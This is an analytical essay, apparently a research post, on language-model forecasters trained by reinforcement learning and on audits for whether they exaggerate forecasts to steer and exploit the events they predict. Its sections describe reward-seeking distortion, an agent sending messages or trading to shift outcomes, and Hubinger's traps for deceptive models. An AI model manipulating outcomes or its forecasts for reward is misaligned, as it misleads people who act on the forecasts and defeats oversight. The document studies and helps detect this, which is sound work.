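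Resets have to cover everything that carries influence from one event to the next. Clearing the forecaster's notebook between events is easy, but it discards useful research. It is better to train note-taking on past events, where giving credit across dates is safe, and to give no such credit once forecasts go public. Nobody can reset a live market or a loan portfolio. Context swapping, which would rotate forecasters among groups of people, is an alternative, but it failed in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation.

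A delay between a forecast and the next one that counts can remove the incentive to distort the first if the effects of the distortion fade. Suppose a distortion adds just over 0.25 to the loss on one forecast but reduces the loss on later forecasts by 1 in the first week, with the reduction halving each week after that. If the forecasts in the first three weeks don't count, the remaining reductions total 0.25, which is too little to offset the added loss. The operator gives up three weeks of data, and the delay would not help with a lasting effect, such as a bankruptcy.

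Delays in scoring give a forecast more time to affect its own outcome. A bank could shorten that time by forecasting whether a borrower will miss a payment in the next three months instead of whether they will default within five years. Even then, a forecast of a missed payment could lead the bank to charge a higher interest rate, which could cause the borrower to miss the payment. To avoid rewarding the forecaster for this effect, the bank would have to train it on fixed records or score only forecasts that nobody acted on.

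## Forecasters now trained by reinforcement learning on real events

AlphaBet is one of several recent language models that developers have trained to forecast real events by reinforcement learning, with the forecast's score as the reward. This sounds like exactly the kind of system that would learn to exploit its influence. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm rewards influence only if the forecast it is scoring could have affected the outcome. The coin with ε = 0.2 shows the four possible combinations:

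| | The scored forecast can't affect the outcome | The scored forecast can affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervised update** | Fits old flips: 0.70 | Refits to each new batch of flips: 0.75 |
| **Policy-gradient update** | Finds the best score on old flips: 0.70 | Finds the best score on live flips: 0.833 |

Only the bottom-right combination rewards a forecaster for influencing outcomes. The left-hand column also includes records that earlier forecasts influenced. If the old flips came from a coin with a published forecast of 0.75, both updates would still give 0.75, because a forecast made during training comes too late to change those flips.

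### Training on events that have already resolved

Most published systems belong in the bottom left cell. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, and later added 100,000 generated by a program. For each Polymarket question, the researchers picked a random date before it closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned and reported a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It trained on each question once, in chronological order. The researchers had every outcome before training started, so no forecast could change one, although they call the training online.

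Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and 5,120 questions that a program had written from news articles. A separate, frozen language model looked up what had happened without seeing the forecasts. The reward was the logarithmic score, and the training program compared four attempts at each question with their average. Both papers tested the models on later questions:

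| Model and test questions | Brier score before training | After training | Larger model, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Qwen3-32B, 500 generated | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |

The model's score of 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on the same questions, so the market was still much more accurate than the model.

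*Future-as-Label* also explains why reinforcement learning is useful for this. In expectation, its reward has the same aim as supervised learning, which is to give the highest probability to what actually happened. But a language model reasons at length before it gives a number, and nobody has a set of correct reasoning to train it on. A policy gradient doesn't need one, because it makes whatever reasoning led to a good score more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore changes how the model learns to forecast but keeps the objective of a supervised forecaster.

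That paper's researchers also fixed the training procedure in advance and did not use results to choose between saved versions, so there was no outer loop. They say they are exploring feedback loops after deployment but did not evaluate any.

### Exaggeration without influence

A forecaster trained this way can still learn to give exaggerated probabilities. In a 2025 paper, Turtel and colleagues first used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt's score with the group's average, as AlphaBet's training does. Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the spread of scores within the group. With that division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

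The researchers attribute this to the division hiding the size of large errors, and a small calculation supports their explanation. Suppose an event has a 75% chance of happening and the attempts are all close to 75%. If the event happens, an attempt that is one percentage point higher than another scores 0.005 better. If it doesn't happen, the higher attempt scores 0.015 worse. The gain is three times as likely as the loss but a third of the size, so they balance and the forecast stays at 75%. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss the same size, but the gain is still three times as likely, so training pushes the forecast towards 100%.

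Such a model would overstate the coin's chance of heads just as a reward-seeking forecaster does, although its training never gave it credit for influencing anything. It would also make exaggerated forecasts of events that nobody can influence, such as tomorrow's weather.

### FutureWorld

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved this kind of training to events that hadn't happened yet. Each day their system collects an average of 2,047 candidate questions from 72 websites, filters out unsuitable ones, and keeps 500 that cover many subjects without much repetition. One question is whether the day's highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F.

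At 20:00 the model makes four attempts at each question. In each attempt it must search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the system stores the searches, the reasoning and the forecast. At 20:30 the next day the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards (again the negative Brier score) and updates the model with GRPO. The update trains the model's choice of search queries as well as its forecasts. On average, about 36% of outcomes aren't available in time. The system discards those questions, which leaves roughly 320 a day.

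Han and colleagues trained three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) for eight consecutive days and tested every daily version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. All three models also improved on a separate benchmark with other types of question, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search. The models were free to read prediction markets, so part of the improvement may come from learning to look up betting odds, a possibility Han and colleagues leave open.

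In practice, FutureWorld rewarded accuracy about events that its forecasts couldn't influence. It therefore doesn't belong in the bottom right cell, even though the outcomes were unknown when the models made their forecasts. For a forecast to influence an event, someone would have had to see it and act on it in the 24 hours before the outcome. Han and colleagues describe no step in which anybody published the forecasts or traded on them, and the model's only contact with the outside world was its web searches.

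An operator could change this without editing the training code. If a company ran the same system and published each evening's forecasts on a website, readers would have a day to react, and the rewards would then depend partly on their reactions.

### Several forecasts, one outcome

Even then, most of the credit for influence might cancel, as it would for AlphaBet, because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. The following derivation, which is not from any of the papers, uses the two parts of the expected Brier loss: the variance of the outcome and the penalty for being wrong.

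Suppose the operator draws K forecasts for a question and publishes their average, and each one-point change in the published average moves the event's chance by L points. All K forecasts start at the fixed point f\*. If one of them changes to f\* + d, the average moves by d/K and the event's chance by Ld/K.

The variance p(1 − p) changes too, but it is the same for all K attempts because they share one outcome. It cancels when the program compares them. Only the penalties differ. The attempt that moved is now wrong by (1 − L/K)d and each of the others by Ld/K, so its expected penalty is higher by

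(1 − L/K)²d² − (L/K)²d² = (1 − 2L/K)d²

Measured against the group's average, which includes its own score, its expected result is

−(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2L/K)d²

This is negative for any d, up or down, as long as L is less than K/2. An attempt therefore can't gain by moving away from the honest forecast, however much more predictable the move makes the event.

The result is different if the program compares each score with a baseline that doesn't depend on this outcome, such as the average score on other questions. The variance then no longer cancels, and the attempt's expected score changes by

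(2f\* − 1)Ld/K − (1 − 2L/K)d²

For a small enough d in the right direction, the first term outweighs the second, so exaggerating gives a net benefit. Dividing by K weakens the incentive in larger groups, because each attempt has less effect on the published average.

For the coin, suppose three attempts report 0.75 and a fourth reports 0.77. The published average is 0.755, and the chance of heads rises from 0.750 to 0.751. This lowers the variance by 0.0005 for all four attempts. The fourth also incurs a penalty of about 0.0004 for being wrong, while the others incur almost none. The fourth attempt has improved by about 0.0001 against a fixed baseline, so training with that baseline strengthens it, but it has done worse than the other three, so training that compares it with them weakens it.

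If all the attempts keep adjusting until none can gain, they settle here:

| Attempts per question | Compared with one another | Compared with an outside baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing to compare | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.767 |
| 16 | 0.750 | 0.754 |

The figures are the same if the operator publishes one attempt at random, because one of the K attempts then has all the influence. The figures apply when the attempts are close together and the program doesn't divide by their spread. If it does, the forecast drifts towards certainty for the reason already given.

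GRPO was designed to reduce noise and save the memory that a learned baseline needs. Its protection against this incentive is a side effect, so a developer could remove that protection while trying to improve accuracy.

### Changes that would reward influence again

Turtel and colleagues' 2025 paper already includes one such change. Its most accurate method, ReMax, replaces the group's average score with a learned estimate. The estimate can reflect how hard a question is, but it doesn't rise or fall with the shared outcome as the group's average does. On resolved questions, this creates no incentive to influence outcomes, because they are already fixed. On live questions with published forecasts, it would bring back the incentive shown in the table's right-hand column.

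A bank would have the same problem if it made one forecast per applicant. Each applicant gets one interest rate and either repays or doesn't, so there is no group of attempts to compare. The training program would have to compare scores across applicants, and forecasts that made their own applicants more predictable would score higher. The bank could instead draw several forecasts for each applicant and set the rate by their average.

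Giving the forecaster other ways to act would also defeat the protection. Suppose three attempts forecast 0.75, while a fourth sends messages that raise the event's chance to 95% and then forecasts 0.95. The first three are now off by 20 points and lose 0.04 each for it, while the fourth loses nothing because it knew about the messages. All four share the gain in predictability, so it still cancels, but only the fourth benefits from knowing about the change. An agent with an email account has many opportunities to do this, while a forecaster that can only search and report a number has few.

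Trading profit is a more likely reward, because many users want it. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each, and each contract pays a dollar if an event happens. If the event's chance is 50%, the agent's expected profit is zero. If the agent can then raise the chance to 52%, its expected profit rises to $20. An attempt that bought no contracts makes nothing, so comparing the two attempts doesn't cancel the gain. The agent also faces no penalty for an inaccurate forecast, because it doesn't have to report one.

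Traders can also try to manipulate the number that settles a contract. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports signs of this in Polymarket contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down within as little as five minutes. The signs are concentrated in bitcoin, by far the most heavily traded. The finding isn't specific to AI traders, but an agent trained on profit from these contracts would have the same incentive.

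So far the profits in the training papers are hypothetical. Turtel and colleagues (2025) simulated a one-share bet on each of the 1,265 test questions and found that the ReMax model would have made $52 on bets costing $433. They used the simulation to evaluate the model, not to train it.

A forecaster can instead be trained to match a market's price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) rewarded small models for matching the current Polymarket price on the site's 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions. A price is less noisy than a single outcome and is available at once. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to the prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But a price is also easier to influence than an event. If an operator published the forecasts or traded on them and read the price afterwards, the model could influence its target within minutes,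 even if nothing else in the world changed. Comparing attempts within a group would also cancel much of this influence, provided all the attempts were scored against the same later price.

Developers can also leave the outcome out of the reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes systems that grade a forecaster's research against written criteria, partly because a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Such a reward gives no credit for influencing the event, even when the forecasts are public. Han and colleagues object that it no longer measures whether the forecaster is right, which is what people want from one. If developers kept whichever criteria produced the best live scores, outcomes would again affect training through the choice of criteria.

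### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Forecasts are more likely to influence events if people have good reason to trust them, and AI forecasters have improved quickly. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Others came second and fifth in the forecasting contest, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a similar result on the institute's benchmark, which compares AI models with elite human forecasters.

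In the results Metaculus released in December, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. Bots also vary a lot in quality, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

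### Who acts on the forecasts

Paying customers already use these systems. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that Mantic, the London start-up whose AI came second in the Metaculus Cup, has companies and government agencies as clients, and that some of them have built its forecasts into their work. One of Mantic's investors told CNA that hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager for the forecasts. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane said that AI forecasting was "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because customers used it in trading decisions. This is a seller's impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible.

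Some developers trade on their systems' forecasts. FutureSearch had a portfolio of $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi and gained 6% between June and September, the Hindustan Times reported. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These sums are small compared with Kalshi's total trading, which was running at $178 billion a year in May, or almost $500 million a day, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026). But an account of that size could still move the price of a thinly traded contract.

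More AI agents are entering these markets. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the investing app Public now lets its users' agents trade on events or use the odds to manage other investments. *Prediction Arena* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI models look for profitable contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and trade them. The benchmark measures models rather than training them, but developers who used its results to choose models would be selecting for live trading performance.

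A forecaster scored on events gains from moving a market price only if people respond to the price in a way that changes the event. Savers might respond this way to the odds of a bank failing, but betting can't change the temperature in Dallas. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that AI strengthens the link between prices and events, because many automated systems read the same public odds and act on them almost at once. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites earlier theory and evidence that traders with enough money can keep a price away from what the available information supports for a meaningful time. Together, these effects could create a feedback loop, but neither paper measures one caused by an AI forecaster.

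Researchers in the field know that forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges that better forecasters will bring. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes as a problem for future work.

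For now, the forecasters people act on seem to be different systems from those that learn from live events. FutureWorld learned from live events, but nobody is known to have acted on its forecasts. Mantic's customers act on its forecasts, but the training run that Han and colleagues attribute to the company used GRPO with a Brier reward on about 10,000 questions that had already resolved. If Mantic moved that method to live questions, comparing forecasts within each group could cancel most of the credit a forecast gets for influencing the outcome, depending on the details of the update. If a hedge fund trained its own copy on trading returns, that credit would not cancel in this way.

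## How to test a deployed forecaster for reward-seeking

Companies don't always publish how they update a forecaster, so an outside auditor may have to test it by experiment. The auditor has to find out whether the system issues particular forecasts because of how they influence events. Showing that the forecasts influence events isn't enough, since that is also true of a forecaster that only tracks events, including those its forecasts have changed.

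### What adapts when the world changes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its main example is a mouse that usually finds cheese to its right. If experimenters moved the cheese to the left for many trials, the mouse would learn to go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

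By this definition, a system may not be an agent even if the process that made it is. If a heater began to cool the room, its thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

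A frozen forecaster, like the thermostat, does not adapt on its own. If the operator retrains it, the retraining process adapts. If an outer loop picks between fixed versions, the loop adapts by switching versions. An auditor who examines only the finished model could therefore miss a process that rewards influence. The test has to cover the whole pipeline and run long enough for the pipeline to respond.

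But the definition is too broad to settle the question by itself, because plain refitting also adapts. If forecasts stopped influencing the coin, refitting would move the forecast from 0.75 to 0.70. Kenton and colleagues accept such results. In one of their examples, a component that only predicts rewards counts as an agent whose goal is accuracy.

### Changing the response but not the honest forecast

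A narrower test follows from the coin's arithmetic, although it isn't in *Discovering Agents*. Take three coins that all land heads 75% of the time after a forecast of 75% and differ only in how they respond to other forecasts:

p = 0.75 + s(f − 0.75)

Here s is the change in the chance of heads, in points, for each one-point rise in the forecast. The usual coin has s = 0.2. The honest forecast is 0.75 for all three, but the forecast with the lowest expected loss is

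0.75 + 0.25s/(1 − 2s)

| Pipeline | s = 0.2 | s = 0 | s = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Routine refitting | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Training or selection by live score | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.714 |

A bank could try this because it decides how interest rates depend on forecasts. For a group of applicants who all have a forecast of 10%, it would keep the present rate at 10% but make the rate around that point rise more steeply with the forecast, or not rise at all. It would then let training continue, alongside a comparison group trained separately under the old rates.

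If the forecasts move in the direction the formula predicts, the pipeline is responding to its own influence, unless a change in who applies moved them. The bank would have to rule that out by checking that the two groups still look alike. If the forecasts don't move, the pipeline may receive no reward for influence, or it may not have had enough data to detect the change. In the coin example, learning by trial and error may take about 29,000 flips per forecast.

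Kenton and colleagues also show how to find out what an adapting system is trying to achieve. The mouse changes direction if ice makes it slide the wrong way most of the time. If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop responding to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. An operator could run a similar test by continuing to publish forecasts but scoring them against fixed records. A pipeline that seeks a good score would stop responding to its forecasts' influence on events, whereas one rewarded for the event itself, such as a trading system with a bet on it, would continue.

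The test's result depends on what the auditor measures. If the auditor leaves the forecaster's score out of the analysis, the test labels the variables that feed into the score as the goal. A forecaster that makes a bank's failure more likely because failure is easy to predict would then appear to have the failure itself as its goal.

### Calibration after publication

An auditor who can't change the environment can still compare published forecasts with what happened next. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. A stable forecaster that can give each case its own forecast is calibrated on the outcomes that follow publication. A reward-seeking forecaster is usually miscalibrated, and the formula that Oesterheld and colleagues derived gives the size and direction of its error.

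This error is far easier to detect than a difference in loss. The forecast of 0.833 is 6.7 percentage points too high, which reaches two standard errors after about 160 flips. With a tenth of the influence, the error is 0.4 percentage points and takes about 48,000 flips to reach the same threshold.

Many forecasters are miscalibrated for ordinary reasons, such as a small training sample, a change in the economy or a training method that pushes forecasts towards certainty. The auditor should therefore compare events that forecasts affect in different ways. On the three coins above, the reward-seeker's forecasts are 6.7 points too high, accurate and 4.3 points too low, while an overconfident forecaster's are too high on all three.

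Retraining that hasn't settled also produces errors, but in the coin example they have the opposite sign. The first supervised forecast is 4 points too low, and the error shrinks with each refit. A persistent error that changes sign with the direction of influence is therefore good evidence of reward-seeking. It doesn't show whether the credit came from the training updates or from an outer loop.

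Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, makes precise what a pass means. For yes-or-no events and squared loss, the auditor calculates the average of

(y − f)(f − ½)

and also the average of (y − f)(h − ½) for the forecasts h of each rival model. If all these averages are zero, no rival would have had a lower loss on the same outcomes, so the forecaster is stable relative to those rivals. The honest coin forecaster has an average of zero on the formula above, and the one at 0.833 has −0.022. Events with positive and negative influence need separate averages, since their errors could otherwise cancel.

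A forecaster can pass and still influence outcomes. Perdomo points out that data from a well-calibrated forecaster can look as if the forecaster had no influence. Passing also doesn't mean that the forecasts are useful. In Perdomo's example, an event's chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster that alternates between 50% and slightly above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, but its loss is about 0.25, the highest any forecaster could get in this example. Forecasting 0% or 100% would reduce the loss to 0.01 and be off by only one point, so a reward-seeker would also come close to passing here.

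An auditor also can't tell from calibration why a forecaster settled on one of several self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank example, where a forecast of 20%, 50% or 95% would prove correct, the auditor could rerun the training in simulation from different starting points. Refitting that starts below 50% should end at 20%. If it keeps ending at 95%, something other than refitting is determining the result, possibly the score.

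A single run is weak evidence of reward-seeking if chance can affect the result. In the two-story example from *Predictors as Agents*, the post whose author withdrew its argument, random drift alone gives the easier-to-predict story a 30% chance of taking over. The chance of this happening in all five of five independent runs is about 1 in 400. Even that result wouldn't prove reward-seeking if predicting the easier story also makes it come true more reliably.

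### Randomly withholding or varying forecasts

To use the calibration test well, the auditor needs to know how strongly each kind of event responds to forecasts. A bank can't learn this by comparing the default rates of customers it labelled high-risk and low-risk. A good model puts customers who are likely to default in the high-risk group, so the rates would differ even if the labels had no effect.

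Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If the event has probability a in one group and b in the other, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

A study of this size finds the effect only about half the time, and raising that to 80% takes about twice as many cases. The formula gives these figures for the coin:

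| Comparison | Chance of heads | Flips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0% or 100% | 60% or 80% | 40 |
| No forecast or 75% | 70% or 75% | 610 |
| Forecast of 74% or 76% | 74.8% or 75.2% | 90,000 |

Extreme forecasts reveal the influence quickly but mislead the people who see them, while small random changes do little harm but need a lot of data. Withholding some forecasts falls between the two on both harm and data. Fybish and Susnjak describe hold-out sets in medicine, where some patients get standard care whatever the model predicts. These patients' outcomes also give the operator unbiased data for retraining, but the patients lose the benefit of a useful warning.

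Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and they detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. The method can therefore work on real records, though an item's position is only a stand-in for a forecast.

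A positive result shows that forecasts influence the event, which gives a forecaster an opportunity to steer, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster does so. A negative result may mean that the influence is too weak to detect in the sample, or that opposite effects cancel. For example, if a high forecast raises defaults by five percentage points among half of the customers and lowers them by five among the other half, the overall rates match. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their method can't rule out influence in such cases. Slow outcomes also make testing harder, because an auditor of five-year loans would have to wait or use only the loans that ended early.

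### Predicting from predictions

Sometimes the operator has only old records and can't run an experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, suggest training a second model that takes both a person's features and the forecast that person received. The aim is to estimate

M(x, f) = E[Y | X = x, do(forecast = f)]

the average outcome for someone with features x if the operator issued forecast f. With that estimate, an auditor could work out both the honest forecast and the reward-seeking one.

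This is generally impossible if the deployed model always gives the same forecast for the same features. Every applicant with a given file then received one forecast, so the records can't show what a different one would have done. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect becomes identifiable in three situations:

- The deployed model adds randomness, and for each person it could have issued any forecast that the auditor wants to evaluate.
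- The forecast depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome's direct dependence on them. If income affects repayment along a straight line but affects the forecast along a curve, any curve in repayment must come from the forecast.
- The forecast takes only separate values, such as "high risk" and "low risk", while the features vary continuously and affect the outcome smoothly. A jump in defaults at the cutoff then comes from the label.

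Without randomness, the test also assumes that the effects of the features and the forecast add together and, in the case of the curve, that the forecast's own effect is linear. The records alone can't confirm these assumptions. If the effect of income on repayment is curved, the second model could wrongly attribute the curve to the forecast, and the auditor would find influence where there was none.

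Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the idea on census data with simulated responses to forecasts. Where the forecast's effect on outcomes was not identifiable, including the forecast as an input made the second model worse at predicting outcomes under a new forecaster. In all three situations where the effect was identifiable, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new forecaster, and a little randomness in the forecasts was enough. The method assumes that one person's forecast doesn't affect anyone else and that forecasts don't change who applies, so it suits private credit scores better than public forecasts of bank runs.

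### Separating the model's effect from ordinary drift

Forecasts can also change who applies for a loan, but the pool of borrowers changes for unrelated reasons too. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called checkerboard detection, which is intended to distinguish changes caused by the forecasts from other changes.

The method replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. If the feature is income, for example, it divides incomes into bands and labels them alternately "approve" and "reject", regardless of the applicants' real prospects. After a set number of applicants, say 1,000, it swaps the labels. If approving people attracts more applicants like them, the number of applicants in a band should grow while its label is "approve" and stop growing after the swap. Changes in the economy are unlikely to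 follow this timetable. The method compares the number of applicants in each band at the start and end of every period, then tests whether the changes depend on the labels.

In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, longer periods and stronger feedback made detection more likely. The method usually worked despite sudden and gradual changes from other causes, but it did badly when sudden changes came more often than the label swaps. On real loan and water-quality data with simulated feedback, it detected all but the weakest effects almost every time. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent.

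False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs without feedback, even though the statistical test used a 1% threshold, so an auditor should repeat a positive result. A group that happens to move from one income band to another within a period can also cause a false alarm or hide a real effect. A negative result is weak evidence if the model has been running for a long time, because little new drift remains once the model's influence has brought the population to a steady state. Detection fell when such a model handled even a quarter of the cases.

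Standard drift detectors don't solve the problem. One that monitored the features often detected the feedback but couldn't identify its cause. Another, which checked for rising error, missed the feedback in every test because a feedback loop can make a model more accurate.

The checkerboard also requires the operator to misclassify people on purpose. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback to try it on. Because the checkerboard replaces the model's predictions with its own pattern, it tests how the population responds to predictions, but can't show that the model was exploiting that response.

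### Questioning a language-model forecaster

A frozen language model may be able to adapt without retraining, because it can read about how its forecasts affect events. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them that the consequences have changed. An auditor could likewise describe the three coins to a model and ask for the probability it would publish. An honest model answers 75% each time, while one that maximises its expected Brier score answers 83.3%, 75% and 71.4%.

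The auditor should ask for an accurate probability without mentioning a score, since a model told to maximise its score might exaggerate only because it was following instructions. The auditor should also ask separately how often each coin would land heads after various forecasts. If the model gets this wrong, its published forecast may be the result of an arithmetic error. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model might detect the test or predict that no one will act on its answer.

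The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposes other behavioural tests in *Agents vs Predictors*. A predictor outputs what it thinks some source, such as a typical helpful AI, would say, while an agent pursues a goal of its own. One test gives the model reliable information about what most helpful AIs do, which should change a predictor's answers more than an agent's. An agent's answers should still change somewhat, because what other helpful AIs do is evidence about what helps. Hubinger concludes that the test can rank models but can't classify a single one, and it works only if the model believes the information.

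A simpler version fills the prompt with examples of the model acting badly. A predictor should infer that the source is bad and continue the pattern, while an agent should return to acting well. For a forecaster, the examples could be wildly overconfident forecasts. If the model copies them, it may be a predictor in Hubinger's sense, or it may be an agent that took the examples as a sign of what the user wanted. If it ignores them, it may have a goal of its own, or training may have taught it to disregard bad examples.

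Hubinger also suggests setting a trap in which a deceptive model might reveal itself. Suppose 99% of deceptive models would recognize the trap. An agent is like one model drawn from that population, so it would probably never fall for it. A predictor's answers reflect the whole population, so about 1% of them should reveal deception, and 300 answers would include at least one such case about 95% of the time. If none do, the model could be a deceptive agent, or it could simply not be deceptive.

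Hubinger's tests don't show whether training rewarded the forecaster for its influence. A model that predicts what a manipulative forecaster would say counts as a predictor, but it could still publish 83.3% for the coin. Hubinger expects this kind of failure to be easier to correct, because information about the source the model is predicting can change its answers.
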